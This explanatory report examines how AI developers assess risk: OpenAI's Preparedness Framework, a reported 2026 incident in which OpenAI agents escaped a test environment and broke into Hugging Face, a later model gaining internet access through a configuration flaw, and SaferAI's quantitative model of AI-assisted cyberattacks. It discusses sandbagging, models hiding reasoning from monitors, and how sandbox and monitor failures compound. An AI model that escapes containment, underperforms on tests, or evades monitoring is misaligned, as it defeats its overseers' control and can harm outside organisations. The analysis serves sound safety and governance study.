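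An advantage of the fixed comparison with 2021 over the moving baseline in the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak scores is that a danger still counts once every rival model poses it too. Elsewhere, though, the framework allows a moving baseline. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the facts, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. A series of such adjustments could still lower the standard far, since each company only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful one.

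OpenAI has a list of *Research Categories* for dangers that it can't yet measure well. They include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), sandbagging (doing worse in tests than in real use), and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these and develop tests, but it hasn't set High or Critical thresholds for them. This is a sensible way to divide up research but a poor guide to the size of the risks, since an ability can be dangerous even if no one has a good test for it.

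OpenAI also applies the criteria with some flexibility. It tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration of AI research could have severely harmful consequences, which OpenAI describes as hard to predict, even though an acceleration is several steps away from any death or damage. OpenAI can test how well a model does research, but it could also test how well a model persuades people, and it stopped tracking persuasion in 2025.

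The 2023 framework treated persuasion as a separate category. OpenAI said it removed the category because many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where a picture came from, and because the risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. It now addresses these risks through its ban on using its products for political campaigning, its investigations of influence operations, and the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec's October 2026 revision, models should help users make their own decisions, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that current models do not yet fully follow the revised text.

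Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion needs a response from society but denies that this excuses the developer. He points to the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could surely do severe harm, so OpenAI's second reason is convincing only for the persuasive abilities of its 2025 models. OpenAI has since returned to the subject because of legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules, has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control.

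### Why a capability threshold is not a limit on risk

Suppose a model succeeds in one out of ten attempts to break into a certain kind of company. If twenty criminal groups can use it and each makes five attempts a year, we should expect ten break-ins a year. If identity checks keep out all but two of the groups, we should expect one. The model's capability, and therefore its rating, is the same in both cases.

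*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes this argument in general form. Capability is a key source of risk but an imperfect measure of it, because risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how able they are, and how well prepared society is. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, it might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.

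Other industries have limits of this sort. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

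OpenAI's thresholds are not based on such numbers. OpenAI defines how serious a harm must be to count as severe, but does not specify what probability of that harm would be too high, or over what period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit a company's yearly cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year period would miss that risk. They also note that OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds" in 2023, although it defined them by what a model could do.

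Koessler and colleagues warn that leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because the people who would do harm may have no access to the model. It can also make a threshold too lax, because if the number of criminal groups doubles after a release, the risk rises but the rating stays the same. A company that sets its thresholds for biology and cybersecurity separately, without estimating the risk at either, may unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk in one than in the other.

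The main reply is that a developer can test a model's capabilities now, but nobody can test the probability of a catastrophe. That probability is hard to estimate because there have been few incidents, the worst events are rare, and the evidence is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that is allowed to release a model only if its estimated risk is below a limit also has a strong reason to produce a low estimate.

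Koessler and colleagues accept most of this. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how harm comes about to work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds in their decisions. The hard part is estimating how much an AI model adds to an attacker's chances, which SaferAI has attempted with a quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks. OpenAI relies mainly on capability thresholds but has not published how much risk it considers acceptable.

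The reply also makes testing sound more exact than it is. OpenAI says its results are lower bounds, and a model that deliberately underperforms could make them much too low. A developer that tests capabilities also still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI made such a decision when it set the High threshold for biology at help for novices rather than help for trained biologists, but outsiders can't see how much risk it chose to accept. Making that decision openly would be hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

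Since February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has based its Responsible Scaling Policy on Risk Reports, in which it argues for an overall level of risk. Such an argument has to cover attackers and safeguards as well as the model, so it can go wrong in more places than a test score can, but a reader who disagrees can identify the mistaken step. OpenAI also has to assess residual risk in its Safeguards Reports, but it does so for one deployment at a time, within its Tracked Categories, and several risks that are tolerable individually may be intolerable together. An overall level is still hard to check if the company states it only in words, since one reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

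### What OpenAI misjudged in July

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on an unreleased model got out of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI could have misjudged what the agents were able to do, how inclined they were to do it, what they could reach, or how well the safeguards worked.

Capability explains the least about the breach, because OpenAI had already rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, a level that covers automated operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In Version 2 of the framework, it had also warned that a model combining such skills with long-range autonomy might get past its monitoring and sandboxing (confinement to a sealed-off computing environment). However, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*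 reports that OpenAI acknowledged how fast its models had improved at such tasks, and that the breach showed the company its safety assumptions had been too weak.

Version 2 makes little use of the agents' propensity, or measured tendency to do harm. Propensity appears in two Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, and among the evidence OpenAI may offer that a model is well aligned, but none of the thresholds depends on it. It would also have been hard to measure well enough. Suppose OpenAI had run 300 independent trials in which no agent tried to leave its test environment. The true rate of attempts could still have been 1%, because that rate produces no attempts in 300 trials about 5% of the time. Over 100,000 later runs, the same rate would produce about a thousand attempts.

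OpenAI misjudged exposure more seriously. The test made sense only if the agents could reach nothing outside it, but they could reach Hugging Face. Version 2 of the framework requires the safeguards for a High model to be in place before an outside release or large-scale internal use, as if exposure began there. Capability tests come earlier, and OpenAI's instructions call for running them on a version of the model that rarely refuses. The model is therefore least restrained when the framework requires the fewest safeguards, so safety depends entirely on the test environment containing it.

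OpenAI's account of its safeguards supports this reading. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the question retrospectively and said the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but was not using them where the agents were. The claim comes from the company whose agents did the damage, and it is easier to design a safeguard against a past attack than a future one. But OpenAI's later measures are consistent with this reading. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone and should train its most advanced models without live internet access.

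California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the claim by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the 80 incidents did happen, they are the kind of evidence that Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to collect, because near misses, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough to count. An assessor could use them to estimate how often agents go beyond their permitted limits per thousand runs, and whether that rate is falling.

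The breach would have counted as severe harm under OpenAI's framework only if Hugging Face had lost hundreds of billions of dollars. By that definition it would be a minor event, and a company that looked only at severe harms could have ignored it. OpenAI instead paused some of its training and began the rewrite.

### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

While it was dealing with the breach, OpenAI was testing a stronger model, Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It added that Astra had played no part in the breach. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model the company had designated Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and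 exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began to release the model on September 3.

The rating system worked insofar as OpenAI noticed the change before release, made it public while still unsure, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI also paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned run on hold. These measures fall short of the general halt in development that Version 2 prescribes until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, although the August announcement said only that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level.

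OpenAI described the safeguards for Critical models in the same post that announced the rating. It had expected to have an updated framework by then but had not published one. OpenAI can argue that the post specified everything the rule requires, but nobody outside the company could compare Astra's safeguards with a standard written before Astra had to meet it. ISO advises setting the criteria first, which guards against this problem.

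The version of Astra that OpenAI released also differed from the one it had rated. OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and added training to refuse harmful requests and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. A Critical model with these safeguards may pose less risk than a High model without them. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also block some legitimate work by people trying to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A risk assessment could weigh that loss against the attacks prevented, but the rating does not help with this. A ranking by capability would not have pointed to the July breach either, because Astra was not the model that broke into Hugging Face.

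### Assessing each stage of development

By November, OpenAI was describing its assessments by stage of development. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one. At every stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on |
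|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed systems without live internet access | Mainly sandboxing and monitoring, because the model's alignment is still uncertain |
| Internal deployment | Employees' practical work, including code, internal messages and more of the internet | More on alignment, controls on the whole system, and monitoring of all use with tools |
| External deployment | Outside people and organisations, and whatever they connect it to | Alignment and system controls, with monitoring in most settings |

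IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post, gives the details of internal access. At that stage, OpenAI worries mainly that a model will get around its restrictions or send sensitive data where it shouldn't. This scheme addresses the problem exposed in July better than Version 2's does, because it includes exposure in the assessment from the beginning, before a model has any users.

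Several layers of protection are safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they fail independently. If a sandbox fails once in 1,000 runs and a monitor misses one escape in ten, an unnoticed escape should happen once in 10,000 runs, assuming the two failures are unrelated. They may be related, because a model that is good at finding flaws may find them in both layers, and a model that hides its reasoning from the monitor may also be the most likely to attempt an escape. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the containment system continuously, which tests it against the kind of search for flaws it has to withstand.

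Containment failed again on September 20, when a model in training exploited a configuration flaw and gained limited access to the internet, as IT之家 reports. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. It has also built a control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds, though software can send a good deal of data in that time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. That overhead gives OpenAI's competitors a reason to do without such monitoring.

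Outside evidence on propensity may come from four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. This could make it harder to establish what models have tried during internal use, because an assessor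 who sees only the incidents that OpenAI's monitors flagged cannot count the ones the monitors missed.

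## SaferAI's quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

A developer that relies on capability thresholds still has to work out how much harm a given test score implies. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tried to quantify that link in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step procedure that begins with a type of attack and ends with an expected loss in dollars per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack.

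The model multiplies four quantities: the number of groups carrying out the attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. This is similar to the security formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence, except that the model measures threat as the number of attempted attacks per year and estimates each quantity twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it. The result is a full risk estimate, with a likelihood, a severity and a period of one year. The model covers the use of general-purpose AI by criminals and spies, so it leaves out anything an AI system might do on its own.

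### Choosing nine attacks out of 560

The first step is to list possible attackers, targets and methods. Murray and colleagues took the attackers from a five-level scale by RAND, an American research institute, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. They took the targets from official British and American lists of critical infrastructure, and the methods from a study of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. Combining the three lists gave 560 scenarios, far too many to model, so they favoured attacks that have been common in the past and dropped implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. They also removed near duplicates and any attack in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

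| Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing a small firm, then redirecting the payment of an invoice |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data for extortion, using bought passwords; stealing login details by phishing and selling them |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a bank or online business with traffic; ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm; ransomware against a large firm |
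| A leading cyber unit, such as a state's | Cutting off power at a regional electricity company; the same at a company about ten times the size |
| The top cyber unit of a leading state | Stealing weapons designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Phishing is sending deceptive messages, and ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Ransomware and electricity each appear twice, with targets of different sizes, so that comparing them might show whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

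In the second step, the researchers break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. They break down the chance of success in the most detail, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. An attack succeeds only if every tactic it needs succeeds. In the ransomware attack on smaller firms, the most likely values without AI are 60% for getting in, 50% for running the attackers' code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for spreading to other machines, 80% for locking the files and about 30% for getting paid. Each figure assumes that the previous step worked. Although no single step looks very hard, the chance of completing these six alone is about 3%. If AI made each step a tenth more likely to succeed, that chance would rise to nearly 6%, so small gains throughout an attack can matter as much as one major new ability.

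Finer steps are easier to match with a test of an AI model, and they show defenders which step to make harder. But splitting a step can make the estimate worse. For example, someone estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such break-ins, but if they are asked about three particular ways in, they may never consider a fourth. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step, or when splitting it would add more error than it removes.

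### Estimating the risk without AI

*Baseline risk* in this method is the yearly loss an attack would cause if attackers had no AI, or none good enough to help. *Marginal risk* is the loss that AI adds, calculated by subtracting the baseline from the loss with AI. The researchers build the baseline from past cases and from police and industry statistics, and a cybersecurity expert then reviews each scenario.

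Murray and colleagues show how they estimated the number of criminal groups in their scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Many criminal groups rent their ransomware from larger operators, and the researchers assumed that eight leading operators had 700 such customers in total. They assumed that about 200 of these were professional groups of about ten people, and that 40% of those groups target firms of the right size. Of the groups that do, they assumed that 40% both steal and lock the victim's data, and that 29% of those break in through a flaw in an internet-facing application. This leaves about ten groups worldwide. Lower and higher assumptions at each stage gave a range from 1 to 40.

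SaferAI found no direct figure for how many attacks a group of ten attempts in a year. It estimated six a week from working hours, then halved that because so small a group could hardly manage that many, which gave about 150 a year. An estimate from historical data gave 350. SaferAI settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Published statistics were little help. One count puts ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million, which would mean more than 400 a day for each of 3,000 criminals, but it may well include every website scan or phishing email.

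Any of these assumptions would be easy to dispute, but a critic can change one at a time and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible with a verdict of "medium risk". For example, assuming that 80% of the groups go after smaller firms, instead of 40%, doubles the number of groups and therefore the baseline loss.

### From a test score to a change in risk

No one can directly observe how much a new AI model will raise a criminal group's chance of getting into a network, so the fourth step is to choose *key risk indicators*. These are measurable features of an AI system's behaviour that give indirect evidence for the quantities in the risk model. They could come from attacks by hired testers, reports of real incidents, or experiments comparing people working with and without AI. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to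 run and allow comparisons between models. They wanted benchmarks that the best models had not yet mastered and that researchers accepted as meaningful. The tasks also had to be relevant, have fixed scoring and allow a ranking by difficulty.

SaferAI used two benchmarks for cyberattacks. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. The fastest human team's time on each exercise indicates its difficulty. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to report.

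The fifth step links the two by asking experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI can solve more than nine times out of ten, and to estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to that AI gets into the network. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their estimates form a curve. When a new model comes out, its test score gives a point on the curve, so nobody has to consult the experts again.

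The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the scenario and makes an estimate alone, with written reasons. The group then discusses the disagreements, each member makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the second estimates. The experts do not have to reach a consensus. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. The result is a *three-point estimate*, a most likely value with a lower and an upper limit.

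This takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario for smaller firms has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to produce 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale, and then revise them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

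AI models do not solve tasks in a neat order of difficulty, which makes it hard to place them on the curve. In the best BountyBench result available to the researchers, an OpenAI model found five flaws, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added these ranks to get 113, then added the ranks of all the tasks, starting with the easiest, and stopped before the total passed 113. This took them to the 14th task, since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105. In the risk model, an AI that had found the 41st flaw therefore counted as unable to solve any task harder than the 14th. The researchers call the procedure imperfect. It could badly understate the danger if an attack needs the skill that the 41st task tests.

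### Combining the estimates

The sixth step puts everything together. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 50 | 80 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 26% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 30% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 | 14% |
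| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $96 million | 4.8 | |

The marginal risk is $76 million a year. The loss becomes 4.8 times as large, although none of the four factors doubles. The number of groups and the chance of success contribute the most, in equal shares. The dollar effect of changing one factor depends on the others. Raising the number of groups from 50 to 80 adds $12 million if nothing else has changed, but $36 million if the other three factors have already risen. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its own multiple divided by the logarithm of 4.8, so it doesn't depend on the order in which the factors change.

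The figure of $96 million is less certain than it looks. Suppose each of the four values with AI has a 90% range from half the stated value to double. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the loss is about $24 million to $384 million, which is entirely above the baseline of $20 million. But one mistaken belief about AI could make all four estimates too high or all four too low. If the errors all move together, the range is $6 million to $1.5 billion, which includes the baseline. An assessor who had only the single figure therefore could not tell whether the evidence shows that AI raises the risk at all.

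Multiplying four best guesses also tends to underestimate the average loss. In the case with unrelated errors, the average is about $137 million, because the overshoots are larger in dollars than the undershoots.

For less tidy ranges, analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value from each factor's range, favoring likelier values, and multiplies them together. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results is the range for the total. In each round, Murray and colleagues draw all the values from one expert's estimates. An expert who expects AI to attract many new criminals may also expect it to make them more successful, and mixing different experts' estimates would lose that connection. But their model doesn't directly link the number of attackers to the chance of success, even though they would expect more groups to try an attack that works more often.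 Cox's objection about factors that rise together therefore applies to their model too.

These ranges reflect uncertainty about the average yearly loss. They do not show how much losses vary from year to year or how likely one enormous attack is. Murray and colleagues say that this probably understates the total when rare attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately. They add that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance of losing more than a given amount, which Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve shows.

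### What the nine models suggest

With the AI available in late 2025, the estimated loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate would rise further if an AI could solve every task in the two benchmarks. The amateur's phishing attack had the largest increase at the 2025 level, because AI already helped to write convincing personal emails and gather information about their recipients. The seven-of-nine result is weak evidence about cybercrime in general, since Murray and colleagues left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make no real difference.

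No single factor of the four was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor, and the written reasons for the estimates include the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. This matters for defenders who assume that AI will simply bring more of the same attacks. The chance of success also rose in seven scenarios, but not in espionage or the theft of data with bought passwords.

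The paired scenarios showed no clear sign that AI helps ransomware groups shift to larger victims. Attacks increased substantially against small firms but only slightly against large ones. The evidence for electricity companies was mixed, because more attackers targeted the large company but successful attacks on it increased less than those on the small one.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One explanation is that clumsy tools get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the way the estimates were made. Murray and colleagues noticed that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. They calculate the average of a quantity such as the number of attackers as

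average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest values are the outer limits of the fitted curve. With limits of 2 and 78 and a most likely value of 10, the average is 20. With limits of 6 and 14 and the same most likely value, it is 10. The estimated risk would halve although nobody had given a reason for it to fall.

The prompts may also have contributed to the two falls. In the prompts published with the method, the researchers told the language model to allow for "real-world friction", since people have to find and correct an AI's mistakes. Its explanations for both falls then mentioned friction. That judgement could be sound for AI tools in 2025, but it is weaker evidence because the prompt suggested the idea.

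Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, and their estimates implied increases that could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. In the simulations based on the human estimates, a minority of very high outcomes pulled the average above at least three quarters of the outcomes. Murray and colleagues describe all these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

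### How good are the estimates?

Murray and colleagues ran a small test of their review process. They gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had replaced with false values and false reasons.

| Step | Original most likely value | False value | The expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
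| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three, and each time his view was closer to the original. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person and three numbers, and he knew in advance that some values might be false. The published log covers only the three altered steps, so a reader can't tell how many of the nine genuine values he would also have disputed. The false numbers may also have influenced him. His 60% for running the code is above the original 50%, and he might have suggested less if he had not just read 85%. Murray and colleagues identify this kind of anchoring as a weakness of having experts review a finished model instead of building their own.

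Experts can catch a bad baseline figure more easily than they can predict the effect of AI, because they can compare the baseline with years of experience of ransomware, while no data connect a Cybench score with a criminal's chance of success. The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

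Some experts were also much better than others at recognising when their estimates were unusual. The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average, as one would hope. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. This check only compares the experts with each other, so it would not detect an error that all nine shared.

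The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The method multiplies the quantities, so moderate differences compound. If the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were each 30% too low, the total would be about a third of what it should be. The simulated specialists also agreed with each other more than the human ones did, perhaps because five versions of one model share the same assumptions. They sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help less, which makes little sense because the researchers had defined that AI as able to do everything the weaker one could.

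Murray and colleagues accept that the language model may be underestimating the risk, and they treat its use as experimental. They argue for using it because the method needs thousands of estimates, few people know both AI and cybercrime well, and a language model would be useful even if it were only as good as a human forecaster. They defend expert judgement by pointing to the nuclear industry, which also relies on it where accidents are too rare to provide enough data. The comparison is limited because SaferAI's experts had to judge AI systems that did not exist yet.

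The best reply is that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly statistics show no change, the model needs correcting. One of the ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI masters BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security firms to see. They would also like to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. The results of such checks will be hard to interpret, because AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, but we would learn more from them than from another round of expert opinion.

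### Tests and defences that keep changing

The method needs benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered, and models master them quickly. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55% by October 2025. Once models solve every task, they all fall at the same point on the experts' curve, even if one is far more dangerous than the rest. An assessor can switch to a harder benchmark, but each expert then has to make 50 new estimates.

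The "current" level of AI in the risk models also dates from October 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, so an assessor would now have to rerun the calculation with new scores, and possibly new tests, before using it for today's models.

Test scores can also understate what a model can do, which would distort every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility in the calculation would matter more than any other factor. Running more scenarios would not reveal the mistake, because they would all depend on the same faulty scores.

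The criminals and their victims also change. Murray and colleagues mention that one well-known ransomware group used to both lock and steal its victims' files but now mostly just steals them. They leave new defences out of their models, even though defenders can use AI too, because they think attackers are likely to adopt it faster. If that is wrong, the models would overstate the risk.

SaferAI also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, with no effective safeguards. The results are therefore closer to the risk before safeguards than to the residual risk that a developer has to judge. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but left it out because people were still getting past the safeguards of the leading models. Leaving it out is equivalent to setting it to one, which is also an estimate, and a developer with better safeguards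 than its rivals would want the results to reflect them. In the invented example, if safeguards kept the AI's help from three quarters of the attackers' activity, the expected loss would be the baseline of $20 million plus a quarter of the extra $76 million, or $39 million. The developer could then compare the $57 million saved with the cost of the safeguards.

### The attacks nobody modelled

The nine scenarios can't be used to calculate a total for all cyberattacks, and the researchers had to narrow each one before experts could estimate it. The scenario for ransomware attacks on smaller firms, for example, covers about ten groups that all break in the same way. It excludes groups that buy stolen passwords, though they do similar damage to similar firms.

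The bigger gap is attacks that have never happened before. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks and could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of malware, but they argue that such attacks probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the nine scenarios resembles that breach, because they all start with a human attacker. Murray and colleagues could still be right about the size of the risk, since ordinary ransomware may well have cost more that year. But the breach shows how quickly a new kind of attack can appear, and a model built on past attacks cannot estimate how often that will happen.

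Even a new attack that someone has thought of is hard to model by multiplying a baseline. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. The experts would have to make up the number who would try with AI, with no past rate to start from.

### Beyond cyberattacks

By December 2025, the researchers had tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it would also work for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation, because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They expect the method to need changes for each area.

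Biology has fewer experts who also understand AI, and very few attacks to learn from, although the lack of recent attacks limits how high the baseline can be. Estimates therefore have to start from earlier steps in the causal chain. Murray and colleagues point to work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who asked how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science students able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, because the risk would not exist without AI. All of the risk is therefore marginal, and the assessor lacks the historical figures that give the ransomware model much of its support.

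Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for bias or labour market disruption. These harms build up through many small decisions by employers, customers and governments, each affecting the next, so there may be no attack to count and no moment when it succeeds. The same difficulty could arise for some kinds of harmful manipulation, a category they do include. For example, a slow loss of trust in vaccines has no organisers, steps or date, unlike a campaign to swing an election.

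## Near-term and long-term risks: the dispute and a survey of 24 risks

SaferAI's model estimates losses for a single year and requires an attacker, a sequence of steps and a countable harm, so it leaves out both a slow loss of trust and a catastrophe that might come in 2050. Researchers have argued for years about whether to focus first on the harms AI already causes or on worse ones that may come later. Assessors take a side, knowingly or not, when they choose which harms to list and what period to cover.

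The argument intensified in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the angry replies. Ryan Calo wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up trends such as growing inequality and the decay of reliable information. He wanted people to focus on privacy, bias and environmental damage because these are "actually happening". Mark Riedl pointed out that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson called the statement an attempt to interfere with regulation, and Emily Bender accused its supporters of distraction tactics and of ignoring the critics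 who had worked on AI's harms for years.

Others fear that long-term risks will be neglected. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) reports that some of them think the problems of advanced AI are far bigger than today's. Nobody can learn from an extinction or compensate its victims, so they argue that the work has to be done beforehand. A society that funds work only on harms it can count, such as those of a biased hiring program whose victims can complain, may never prepare for a disaster that has no victims yet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

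Whether we can address both near-term and long-term risks depends on which resources are scarce and how talk of extinction is supposed to use them up. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that such talk distracts from present harms and questions each step. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply and may also explain the talk. Even if the talk did bring in money, present harms wouldn't necessarily get less attention. The argument is stronger for technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. The paper accepts that this could draw effort away from current harms.

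### Testing the distraction claim on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

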